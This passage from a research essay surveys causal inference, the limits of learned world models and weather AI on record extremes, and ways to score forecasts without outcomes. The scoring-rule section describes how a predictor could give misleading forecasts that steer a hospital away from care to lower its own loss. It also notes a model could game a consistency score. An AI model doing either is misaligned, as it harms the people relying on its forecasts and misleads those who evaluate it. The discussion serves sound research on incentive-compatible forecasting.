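Without a coin, she can adjust for the weather. Suppose half of all days are cold, and she charges the low price on 80 per cent of cold days and 20 per cent of warm ones. On cold days the kiosk sells out with probability 0.3 at the low price and 0.2 at the high price. On warm days the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. In the raw records, the kiosk sells out on 42 per cent of low-price days and 60 per cent of high-price days, which makes price cuts look harmful. The adjustment formula weights each kind of weather, z, by how common it is overall:

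P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

This is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60 for the low price and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 for the high price, so cutting the price helps.

The calculation is valid only if the weather is the only thing that influences both price and sales. Statisticians call this assumption conditional ignorability. If the owner also raises her price during festivals and does not record them, the formula gives a wrong answer, even though the records may look normal. Both prices must also have occurred in both kinds of weather. If she had never cut the price on a warm day, the formula would still include P(sells out | low, warm), which would be a query outside the support.

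If the causal diagram is known and no two variables share a hidden cause, observations are enough to answer every interventional query about combinations of values that occur in the data. Assumptions about the shape of the functions relating causes to effects can replace knowledge of the diagram. Ibeling and Icard cite linear functions with non-Gaussian noise, for which observations alone reveal which variable causes which if no causes are hidden.

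Counterfactual queries need further assumptions. In a laboratory, chemists may assume that two samples of an element are identical, so that one sample shows what would have happened to the other under the same treatment. Another common assumption is monotonicity. Suppose the recovery rate is the same with and without a drug. Monotonicity here means that the drug never harms anyone, which excludes xor wiring, where the drug helps some patients and harms others. Given the equal recovery rates, it follows that the drug doesn't help anyone either.

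*Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) replaces such all-or-nothing assumptions with a prior over SCMs. A query counts as identifiable if some estimator in a chosen class comes within ε of the true answer with probability at least 1 − δ over models drawn from the prior. If the prior gives the chain wiring 95 per cent of the weight, an estimator that always answers 1 to the query about forcing X on is correct 95 per cent of the time. The query is then identifiable with δ at 5 per cent, although the two copies of Xia and colleagues' network would still differ by 0.5.

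To find an estimator, Bynum and colleagues draw many structural causal models from the prior, simulate data from each and train a network to predict the known answer. In one experiment, the effect of a randomized treatment varied between people because of a hidden factor. With 100 observations, the network could estimate the average effect for people with a given visible feature from observed cases alone. It could estimate the effect on a particular person only if the data included that person's simulated twin, with the same hidden factor and the opposite treatment. Simulated experiments on other people did not help. Even with twins, when outcomes were noisy, one network design explained 89 per cent of the variation in individual effects and another only 47 per cent. Some results got worse with more data.

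The method is useful because it gives a measured error rate for a finite sample instead of an abstract guarantee. But it measures that rate on worlds drawn from the prior, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the actual world resembles them. A posterior over causal theories also depends on the prior.

### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

A model that continues a record can confuse association with intervention even when no one asks it a causal question. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly for those records, that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

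Now the model chooses a box by sampling from its forecast of what the expert would do. It still predicts that the box contains the prize with probability 1, but because it chose at random, the true probability is 1/2. In the records, the expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the location determined the choice. When the model chooses, the correct forecast is P(prize | do(box)), which treats the choice as no evidence about the location.

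In a second example, the model chooses among five slot machines. The expert in the records picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best machine pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the model picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing. Its probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.2 to 0.08. If it treats its own pick as an expert's, the probability rises to 0.33, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 even though it lost. Ortega and colleagues show six runs of 20 rounds each. In two of the three runs where the model treated its picks as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine, while in all three where it treated them as interventions, it mostly played the best one by the end. Six runs are too few to be a test, but the probabilities calculated above do not depend on them.

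More records of the expert do not remove this confusion, because even a dataset with every possible sequence of picks and payouts would still come from someone who knew the best machine. One remedy is to have the expert watch the model play and say after each pick what they would have done, so the model learns from those answers instead of its own picks. This requires an expert during training, and Ortega and colleagues considered learning from old records alone an open problem. The confusion also disappears if the model can see whatever the expert knew.

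A language model may treat text it wrote itself as evidence about the world. In medical writing, for example, the words "the biopsy confirmed cancer" usually come from a doctor who has seen a biopsy result. If a model writes these words in a made-up case history and then continues, it may treat them as evidence about the patient. Developers now also train language models on feedback about the models' own text, which should reduce the problem somewhat. The problem also applies to systems that only answer queries, because an answer is also an action. Heitzig (2026) notes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that a predictor that models the causes of its own report should treat the report as an intervention rather than as evidence.

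### What robust behaviour would imply

The results above limit what a learner can infer from data. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), from Google DeepMind, instead proves what must be true of a system that already copes well with interventions. The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and gets a reward that depends on the decision and on the state of its environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by forcing a variable to a value, and tells the agent what changed. If the agent still decides optimally after every such change and every random mixture of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the reward. This is true of almost all environments, again with exceptions of measure zero.

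A bet on the lights illustrates the reconstruction. An agent wins if it correctly guesses whether Y will be on. Someone announces that they will force Y off with probability q and otherwise force X on. If a is the probability that forcing X on turns Y on, then Y will be on with probability (1 − q) × a. An optimal agent bets on "on" while this probability is above 1/2 and changes its bet to "off" when q exceeds 1 − 1/(2a). If the agent changes its bet at q = 0.5, then a is 1 and the wiring is the chain. If it bets on "off" as soon as q is above zero, then a is 1/2. An observer can therefore work out a by raising q and noting when the agent changes its bet, without asking it about causes.

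Real agents make mistakes, and Richens and Everitt show that when an agent's shortfall in reward is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

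This theorem supports the idea that learners can acquire causal knowledge, because it rules out a system that responds well to every intervention using correlations alone. It is compatible with the hierarchy theorem because it does not guarantee that training will produce a system that responds this well. Richens and Everitt write that if the training data do not identify the causal model, an agent cannot learn it and so cannot generalize in this way. Developers cannot assume that a system is this robust, and confirming it would require tests under many interventions, including those for which nobody has an answer. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment before the reward, though Richens and Everitt expect to be able to drop this assumption. Even an agent that is perfectly robust in their sense has shown knowledge only of interventions, not of counterfactuals.

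*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that is optimal only for immediate results need not have learned how its actions change the world. It suggests there may be a hierarchy of agents, like Pearl's hierarchy of queries, in which broader abilities require more causal knowledge. A system with an excellent record on everyday forecasts might be at the bottom of this hierarchy.

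### Experiments that other people ran

A language model's training data are observations in the sense that the model did not intervene in anything, but many of the texts report interventions by others. A sentence such as "we assigned 400 patients at random, and 60 per cent of those who got the drug recovered" is information about do(drug), even for a reader who never treated anyone. Pearl, quoted by Xia and colleagues, denied that deep-learning systems would ever answer questions about interventions "as long as they use only rung-one data", meaning associations. Text that describes experiments goes beyond rung-one data. The training data also contain wiring diagrams, textbooks on mechanisms, and accounts of how people made their decisions, all of which can supply the assumptions that statistics cannot.

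Language models may therefore still be able to answer interventional queries, but the hierarchy theorem implies that their answers must draw on reported experiments or on assumptions about causes, which may be wrong or may not apply. An experiment by Bynum and colleagues illustrates the problem of applying results elsewhere. They varied how much of the data came from experiments, which set a treatment at levels unlike those in the population of interest. Adding experimental data helped greatly when hidden causes were strong. But a network with only experimental data did worse than one with no experimental data, because it had no information about the treatment levels that people actually received.

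Tests of causal reasoning in language models have so far been hard to interpret, because a model can correctly answer a question such as "does smoking cause cancer?" by recalling one of the many texts that state the answer. Richens and Everitt cite work from 2023 in which large models reached the best accuracy then known on causal reasoning benchmarks, and other work from the same year that disputes whether the models were reasoning causally. A model that recalls answers is still useful as a world model for questions that researchers have studied. But its correct answers are poor evidence that it can answer a new question, where it has no conclusion to recall and would have to combine experimental results and mechanisms itself.

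Directly manipulating a network gives somewhat better evidence. Richens and Everitt describe a study by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a small version of GPT, a type of language model, on move lists from the board game Othello. When they altered the network's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that could not arise in the training data. The network was evidently using this record to make predictions, much as a causal model would. Vafa and colleagues later found that such networks tend to confuse boards that have the same legal moves, which suggests that the record may contain little more than the original task required.

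Reported trials can give a language model much of what it needs to answer questions about medicines. But the relevant experiments may not exist for an unprecedented policy or a new kind of catastrophe. The model then has to build an answer from results about the parts, which carries the same risk as predicting the joint effect of two drugs from records of each drug alone.

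## Whether learned models foresee unprecedented extremes

Weather forecasting is a good test of how learned models handle queries that their training data doesn't cover. Storms regularly break records, and anyone can check a forecast within days. Forecasters can also compare learned models with physics-based ones. If both start from the same observations and only the physics-based model correctly predicts a record storm, the storm was predictable and the learned model's training is the likely reason it missed the storm.

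### Two kinds of weather model

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion to calculate how the air will move, warm and cool. FourCastNet, one of the first learned weather models, contains no such equations. It receives 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, for the whole globe and predicts their values six hours later. For a five-day forecast, it takes 20 of these steps, using each output as the next input. Its training data, about 54,000 six-hour steps from 1979 to 2015, come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physics-based model with observations.

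Learned models that give a single forecast usually minimize squared or absolute error instead of log-loss. As with log-loss, rare storms have little weight in training, and storms missing from the training data have none. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 papers that compare learned models with physics-based ones. Learned models do very well on ordinary measures. GraphCast, for example, beat a leading physics-based model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

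Physics-based models have weaknesses too. Their grids are too coarse for individual thunderstorms, so they use approximate formulas that work on most days but may work less well in extreme weather. Their equations of motion, however, are not limited to the range of past weather, so these models are a useful comparison for learned ones, provided that both start from the same estimate of the current weather. But early studies often started the learned models from ERA5 and the physics-based ones from something else. Many also used ERA5 to judge the forecasts, which can favour models trained to reproduce it.

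### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Meteorologists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the records. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans by deleting from their data every moment when the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa, and stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. The deleted moments made up a quarter of the data and included roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.

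They then trained FourCastNet from scratch on the remaining data. For comparison, they also trained it on the full data and on a version missing a random quarter of the data but no strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. Each network forecast each cyclone from 51 slightly different starting conditions, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per dataset.

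Hurricane Lee in 2023 was one of the 20. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. The networks whose training data included strong cyclones predicted this about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. These networks predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in their forecasts indicated an error.

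The other cyclones showed the same pattern. When the forecast began while the cyclone was still weak, the cyclone strengthened for about a day and then almost stopped strengthening near 988 hPa, the limit of the training data. When the cyclone was already beyond that limit at the start, the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

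The missing storms caused this failure, since removing a random quarter of the data did little harm. Yet the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others at predicting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 cyclones. This is a real example of two predictors with similar average losses disagreeing about situations absent from one predictor's training data. The networks trained without strong cyclones consistently forecast the strongest storms as closer in strength to those in their training data, and underestimating a storm is the dangerous kind of error for anyone deciding whether to evacuate.

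The reduced data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the networks. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the networks had learned a basic law of cyclones. Above the lowest layer of air, the force from the pressure difference nearly balances the forces that come from the storm's rotation and the Earth's:

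g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the networks had trained on strong cyclones. A network can thus predict a cyclone's strength fairly well even when its forecasts violate the underlying physical law, much as the network trained on planetary orbits predicted positions without learning Newton's law of gravitation. Since both kinds of cyclone network violated the balance, the violation does not explain the difference between them.

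### Extrapolation and translocation

The same study had more encouraging results with networks trained on data that excluded strong cyclones from either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic but left the rest of the tropics unchanged. These networks predicted that every tested cyclone in the excluded region would strengthen, and many of the pressures they forecast were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific cyclones, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset.

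The network applied what it had learned in one ocean to another. It could instead have learned that cyclones in one ocean never become strong, because the inputs indirectly reveal where a storm is. Its forecasts were still worse overall than those of the fully trained networks, possibly because it had fewer strong cyclones to learn from. The Western Pacific alone accounts for about half of all strong cyclones.

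*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extrapolation, which is predicting a stronger event from weaker ones, from translocation, which is predicting an event that is new to one region from similar events elsewhere. Its case study is the storm that hit the United Arab Emirates on 16 April 2024. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that one station recorded 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, and that Dubai Airport got 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth.

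The rainfall in Dubai was about twice the region's highest value in the training data, yet Messori and colleagues report that a learned model predicted it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to translocation, since rain that is unprecedented in Dubai is familiar in wetter parts of the world. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the experiment on oceans. But Dubai is a single case that people chose to study because the rain was so extreme, so it can't show how often learned models miss such storms or predict ones that don't occur.

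### Records around the world

Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on many records instead of one storm. They give the result in the title of their 2026 *Science Advances* paper, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Messori and colleagues note that several case studies agree with this comparison, and that learned models underestimate how often records are broken and by how much. They consider the evidence on records narrower than the evidence on extremes within the range of the training data. Within that range, learned models are mostly better at predicting extreme temperatures and cyclone paths, while physics-based models tend to be better at predicting an event's intensity.

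Success in forecasting record weather can be less surprising when the record is for a series of storms. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong* (Chan and Kwok, 2025) describes four episodes of the heaviest category of rain within eight days, a local record. Global AI models captured two of the major rainstorms, including at a lead time of one week. However, a series of storms can be unprecedented even if each storm resembles earlier ones.

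An event of ordinary strength can still be unusual in other ways, as when a cyclone turns suddenly. Learned models are good at predicting cyclone paths because these depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are common. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared the learned model Pangu-Weather with physics-based models on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted paths more accurately overall, but less accurately for rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

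### Better paths, weaker winds

FourCastNet is old by the field's standards and gives a single forecast for each starting condition, whereas newer models produce many. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these newer models with a leading physics-based system on 178 tropical cyclones. It turned each model's predicted positions for a cyclone into a probability map and computed the map's log-loss at the places where the cyclone actually went.

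The learned model FGN had a lower log-loss than the physics-based system for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. The average log-loss was 12.13 nats for FGN and 13.06 for the physics-based system. The difference of 0.93 nats means that FGN typically gave the true position about 2.5 times as much probability density as the physics-based system did.

However, FGN and a second learned model, GenCast, predicted peak winds that were too weak for roughly the first week or more, and the possible futures each model generated were too similar. The physics-based system's average error in peak wind stayed below 10 per cent. Although the developers had fine-tuned both learned models on a more detailed source, the models' winds and pressures still resembled those in ERA5, which underestimates the strongest winds. A model that matched ERA5 perfectly would therefore still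 predict winds that are too weak, and more training on ERA5 would not correct this error.

The results on paths are consistent with the experiment with deleted cyclones. Even FourCastNet predicted the paths of Category 5 cyclones well without having seen any, and had trouble only with their strength. Chalumeau and colleagues withheld no strong cyclones from training, so most of their storms probably had close counterparts in the data. Their study shows that learned models have become very good at a task the data cover, but it gives much less evidence about how they would handle a cyclone stronger than any before it.

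One of their findings does support the view that a network's inductive bias can produce behavior that the training objective doesn't specify. FGN's objective scores the wind and the pressure at each place separately, so it never directly rewards the right combination of the two. FGN still predicted strong winds together with low pressures almost as consistently as they occur in the reference data. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 in FGN's predictions and −0.88 in the reference data; a value of −1 would mean that stronger winds always accompany lower pressures. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that a realistic relationship does not prove that the network learned the mechanism behind it.

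### Generating a storm on request

StormGen seems able to generate storms more extreme than those it was trained on, which FourCastNet could not do. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues built it to produce realistic sequences of hourly rainfall for southeast Texas (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). They withheld from training the 96 stretches of rainfall with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm from the storm's first hours.

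For a typical withheld storm, 34.4 per cent of these versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak. For a storm that lasted 40 hours and peaked at 80 mm per hour, that means lasting 32 to 50 hours and peaking at 64 to 100 mm per hour. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

FourCastNet and StormGen were given different queries, however. FourCastNet has to predict from the current weather whether a cyclone will become extreme. StormGen receives the first hours of rain and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, so it only has to predict what such a storm would look like. The storms removed from the training data also differed. Tsao and colleagues removed rare combinations of duration and intensity, and Harvey's rain came in repeated bursts. StormGen's training data may still have included similar bursts in shorter storms, whereas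 the reduced cyclone data contained nothing like the core of a Category 5 cyclone.

StormGen also overestimated rainfall. For two watersheds in the Houston area, its middle estimate for 24 hours of Harvey's rain was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to make storms too long and too wet, and advise against using its storms to estimate probabilities without correction. The preprint is also unfinished in places, with conflicting figures for a later flood experiment that uses stand-in data instead of StormGen's output. The result for withheld storms is promising but needs independent confirmation.

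### Searching for storms that could have happened

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, looked for unprecedented storms close to ordinary ones. Their model was Hurricane Sandy, which turned sharply west in 2012 and hit the East Coast of the United States, unlike any other hurricane on record. They started from the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022 and searched for small changes that would have turned Fiona into a second Sandy. The search used gradient descent, as in training a network, but adjusted the starting weather instead of the parameters. It minimized

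(forecast strength at the target − desired strength)² + penalty for changing the starting weather + penalty for abrupt changes in the first hour

After 1,000 rounds, the altered Fiona turned west and reached the target with a pressure of 919 hPa, below Sandy's 940 hPa. Four other hurricanes gave similar results, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa. Small changes to the hurricane mattered less than changes to a trough (a dip in the high-altitude winds) to its west. In the altered forecast, the hurricane and the trough merged into one storm.

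Hakim and Agrawal made this forecast with NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves the equations for large-scale air movements and uses a neural network only for processes that its grid cannot represent. Solving the equations can show how a hurricane and a trough would interact even if no such interaction has occurred before. But the grid was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and the researchers had not yet checked the storms in a detailed physics-based model.

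The search also doesn't show how likely such a storm is. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting weather, none of the resulting storms came close to the one they had found. The trough's temperature was near the limit of what weather balloons had measured at that time of year. An emergency planner could use the storm to test a flood plan, but not to decide how much to spend on flood defences.

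### Estimating how rare an extreme is

Estimating the probability of rare weather extremes would require simulating the atmosphere for a very long time. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, tested whether a learned model can shorten this work. They treated a simplified physics-based climate model as the real world and trained a network on 100 years of its simulated weather. They then ran the climate model for 50,000 separate summers to measure how often week-long heat waves of each severity occur in France and the US Midwest.

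The network simulated 50,000 summers in which heat waves occurred at the wrong frequencies, even those that should occur every few decades. Its estimate was correct for French heat waves that occur about once in 2,000 years, but only because its frequency curve, which was wrong elsewhere, happened to cross the true curve at that point.

The same network was very useful for choosing which simulations to continue. The researchers ran 400 summers in the climate model, pausing at intervals so the network could forecast which summers were likely to have a heat wave. They copied those summers and stopped some of the others, then corrected the final probabilities for this selection. If they made four copies of a summer, for instance, each copy would count for a quarter. This method gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while a plain run of 400 summers was accurate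 only up to about once in 50 years.

Poor forecasts from the network would not make the result wrong, because the climate model still calculated what happened in each summer. They would mostly waste computing time. The method requires a trusted climate model, though, and the test shows only that the method recovers that model's own frequencies. If the climate model gets real heat waves wrong, the estimates will be wrong too.

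### When a new event has familiar parts

These studies expose a problem with the idea of a training distribution's support, because whether a query counts as covered depends on which features one compares. The whole atmosphere never returns to exactly the same state, so every forecast is about a new state if one compares complete states. But a Category 5 cyclone is no more novel than a winter storm off Iceland if one compares only the pressure at the storm's centre.

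The experiments suggest judging whether an event is out-of-distribution by checking whether the training data include the same mechanism at similar strength. FourCastNet could predict strong Atlantic cyclones from strong Pacific ones because the same process drives both. It could not predict them from equally deep storms at higher latitudes, which a different process drives, or from weak tropical cyclones, which share the process but never reached the required strength. Sun and colleagues similarly recommend looking for dynamically similar events worldwide before calling an event out-of-distribution.

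The parts also have to interact in a familiar way. A network trained on many hurricanes and many troughs may still be wrong about what happens when they merge. A physics-based model has an advantage because its equations apply to any combination. This lends some practical support to Bengio's hope that a predictor built on causal theories can answer queries beyond its records. But such a predictor would have to obtain those theories, and the equations of motion came from centuries of physics and experiments, not from 37 years of weather maps.

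Applying the test requires knowing which past events share a mechanism with the new one. Before they trained any network, meteorologists knew that Atlantic and Pacific cyclones share a mechanism. Without that knowledge, they could have mistaken the storms at higher latitudes for relevant examples and expected the network to succeed.

### Beyond the weather

A general world model could do better than FourCastNet on the same cyclones because its training data would include meteorology textbooks and it could run a physics-based model as a tool. Sun and colleagues expect their result to apply to other learned weather models because these are trained in much the same way, but they tested only one network and one type of extreme. Their result does not establish that all learned systems are unable to extrapolate.

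FourCastNet's type of failure is more likely to recur in other domains, where a world model could also have an excellent average score while systematically underestimating the most severe cases. A developer could reuse the experiment's design by ranking past epidemics or financial crises by severity, removing the worst from the training data, and testing whether the model anticipates them. For the test to be informative, the developer would also need to train a second model on equally little data that still includes severe cases.

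This would be much harder with text than with weather maps. The model has to be trained from scratch, because the effects of severe cases are hard to remove once it has trained on them. Training one FourCastNet took about a week on four graphics processors, and Sun and colleagues trained 25. Training a large language model takes far more computation. Deleting the reports of the 2008 financial crisis also wouldn't be enough, because later laws, memoirs and economics textbooks refer to it.

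Social and technological catastrophes also lack a physics-based model for comparison. Such models may cover parts of them, such as the spread of radioactive fallout after a nuclear war, but not whether the war starts. If a learned model gave a low probability to a war that then broke out, nobody could run a better model from the same starting point to check whether the war had been predictable.

Outside weather, it is also unclear what would be equivalent to a storm in another ocean. Bank runs in one country may be good evidence about bank runs in another, but economists could reasonably disagree about whether a much larger crisis would be a stronger version of earlier ones or would work differently. The first use of a new technology may have no earlier case with the same mechanism, even a milder one. In such a case, passing every test on withheld crises would show only that a model can predict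 more severe cases of the kinds it was trained on.

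## Whether errors can be found when no outcome arrives

Researchers could test FourCastNet on storms withheld from training because they had records of what those storms did. No such records exist for what would have happened if every airport had closed in January 2020, or for a catastrophe without precedent. If people could still tell good answers from bad ones on such queries, the dispute over targets would matter less, because they could use only the good answers.

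### Making the outcome arrive

The most direct way to check a forecast about an action is to take the action, but people usually ask for forecasts about several actions and then take only one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit deciding which patients get extra care. For one type of patient, the risk of death is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. If the unit asks a model to forecast both risks and chooses the option with the lower forecast, the other forecast is never checked against an outcome, so it adds no penalty however wrong it is.

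A predictor can lower its loss by exploiting this. If it reports both risks correctly, the patient gets extra care, and the expected log-loss is 0.500 nats. If it reports 90 per cent without extra care and 95 per cent with it, the patient gets no extra care. The forecast of 90 per cent is then correct, and the expected log-loss is only 0.325 nats, because whether the patient dies is easier to predict when the risk is 90 per cent than when it is 20 per cent. Log-loss is strictly proper for each forecast taken alone, but the pair of forecasts with the lower loss raises the patient's risk of death from 20 to 90 per cent.

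Training on a fixed set of old records does not reward a model for influencing outcomes through its forecasts, since those forecasts can't change what the hospital did years ago. Hudson lists ways this behaviour could arise anyway, such as a model searching for the forecast with the best expected score, or competition between companies favouring models whose forecasts come true in use.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, offer a remedy, which is to choose the action partly at random. Let d be the probability of taking a particular action. If the decision maker takes it, the predictor receives

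weighted penalty = (1/d) × log-loss of the forecast for that action

The predictor receives this penalty with probability d, so on average the two factors cancel, and every action counts as if somebody had tried it. In the hospital, the expected total penalty for honest forecasts is 0.500 + 0.325 = 0.825 nats, whichever option the unit favours. Reporting 95 per cent for extra care raises it to 2.73 nats. This is a decision scoring rule, meaning a score for forecasts that guide a decision, and it depends on the probability of the chosen action. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the decision maker never takes some action, no scoring rule can make honesty about all the actions the only best policy.

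Weighting corrects the average penalty but increases its variance. Suppose the forecast for an action is 0.5, so its log-loss is 0.693 nats whatever the outcome, and the decision maker takes the action with a probability of one in 100. The weighted penalty is then 69.3 when they take the action and zero otherwise. Its average is still 0.693, but its standard deviation is 6.9. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average takes about 9,900 decisions, or about a million if the probability is one in 10,000. In both cases, they take the action in only about 100 of those decisions, and only those provide information about the forecast's accuracy.

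In the hospital, that means denying care to about a hundred patients who need it. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. Chen and colleagues show that when experts are paid by such a score, the largest possible payment grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. The method suits choices that recur often and do little harm when they go wrong, such as prices at a kiosk, but not drastic ones such as closing every airport, which governments will not do a hundred times to check a forecast.

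Two other schemes avoid the random choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* considers an expert who recommends an action that the client always takes. An ordinary accuracy score would favour an action that is certain to fail over a better one with several possible results. The client can instead give the expert a share in the results. The paper proves that this can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and how good its result will be on average, but not about the probability of any particular result, such as a fatal side effect. The client also has to measure how good each result was, which brings back the proxies for human values that predictors were meant to avoid.

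Hudson's own scheme uses two predictors and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. An action with an easily predicted result raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the client towards it. In equilibrium, the client takes the best action and gets honest forecasts about it. Honest forecasts about the other actions do not lower the predictors' rewards, but mostly do not raise them either. One variant rewards this honesty by choosing actions on which the predictors disagree, but even slight errors in their forecasts would then make the choice random. The proofs also assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. Competition can remove a motive to mislead, but if both predictors learned the same mistake from the same records, their scores would be equal and would not reveal it.

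### Comparing answers with one another

Some errors can be found without outcomes by checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a dock strike next year, and 0.5 to a fuel shortage if there is a strike. The probability of a strike and a shortage together must then be 0.15. If the model assigns 0.25 instead, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

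A bettor could make money from such a clash. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a model that gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock's price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The last figure should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. A bettor who bought bets on the fall and the rise at the model's prices and sold a bet on the combination would gain 0.011 per unit staked whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when some single probability distribution agrees with all of them. Incoherent answers therefore can't all be correct readings of any single posterior, whatever the prior. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for comparing a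 language model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models on ten rules, including the one about conditional probabilities. A model failed on a set of questions if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving two rival parties a combined 110 per cent chance of winning an election. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the conditional rule on 41 per cent of the sets drawn from forecasting websites and 66 per cent of those drawn from news articles. It also failed a simpler rule, that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to one, more than half the time.

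All the original questions had resolved, so the researchers could check whether coherent forecasters were also accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. Failures of the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions, so the rule looks like a useful substitute for outcomes. The negation rule was much less dependable, with correlations of 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the models that broke it more tended to be more accurate.

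Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models do better at both tasks. They also filtered out odd combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production, because they considered them off-distribution. This was sensible for a benchmark, but it means the correlation was measured on familiar combinations of events whose outcomes arrived within months. Relying on it for an unprecedented catastrophe is a further extrapolation.

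Newer models still fail such checks. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 related events in the next day's trading, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit that a bettor could guarantee from a model's inconsistencies ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, a hundredfold difference. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216.

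Most of their further experiments used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could make its answers about ten times less coherent. One of the most harmful was that the requester knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70 per cent. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. The model could evidently make its answers consistent when it produced them together, but this doesn't show that it had learned anything more about the stock.

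A developer might use coherence to correct a model as well as to test it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews evidence that training can make language models more coherent and proposes a penalty for incoherence. Paleka and colleagues tried correcting answers without training the model, using a program that asked it several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. The adjusted answers obeyed the rule used for the correction more often, but did not reliably do better on other rules or become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency score could learn to raise the score without forecasting better. A forecaster that always answers 0.5, for instance, passes the negation rule and two others, though it fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

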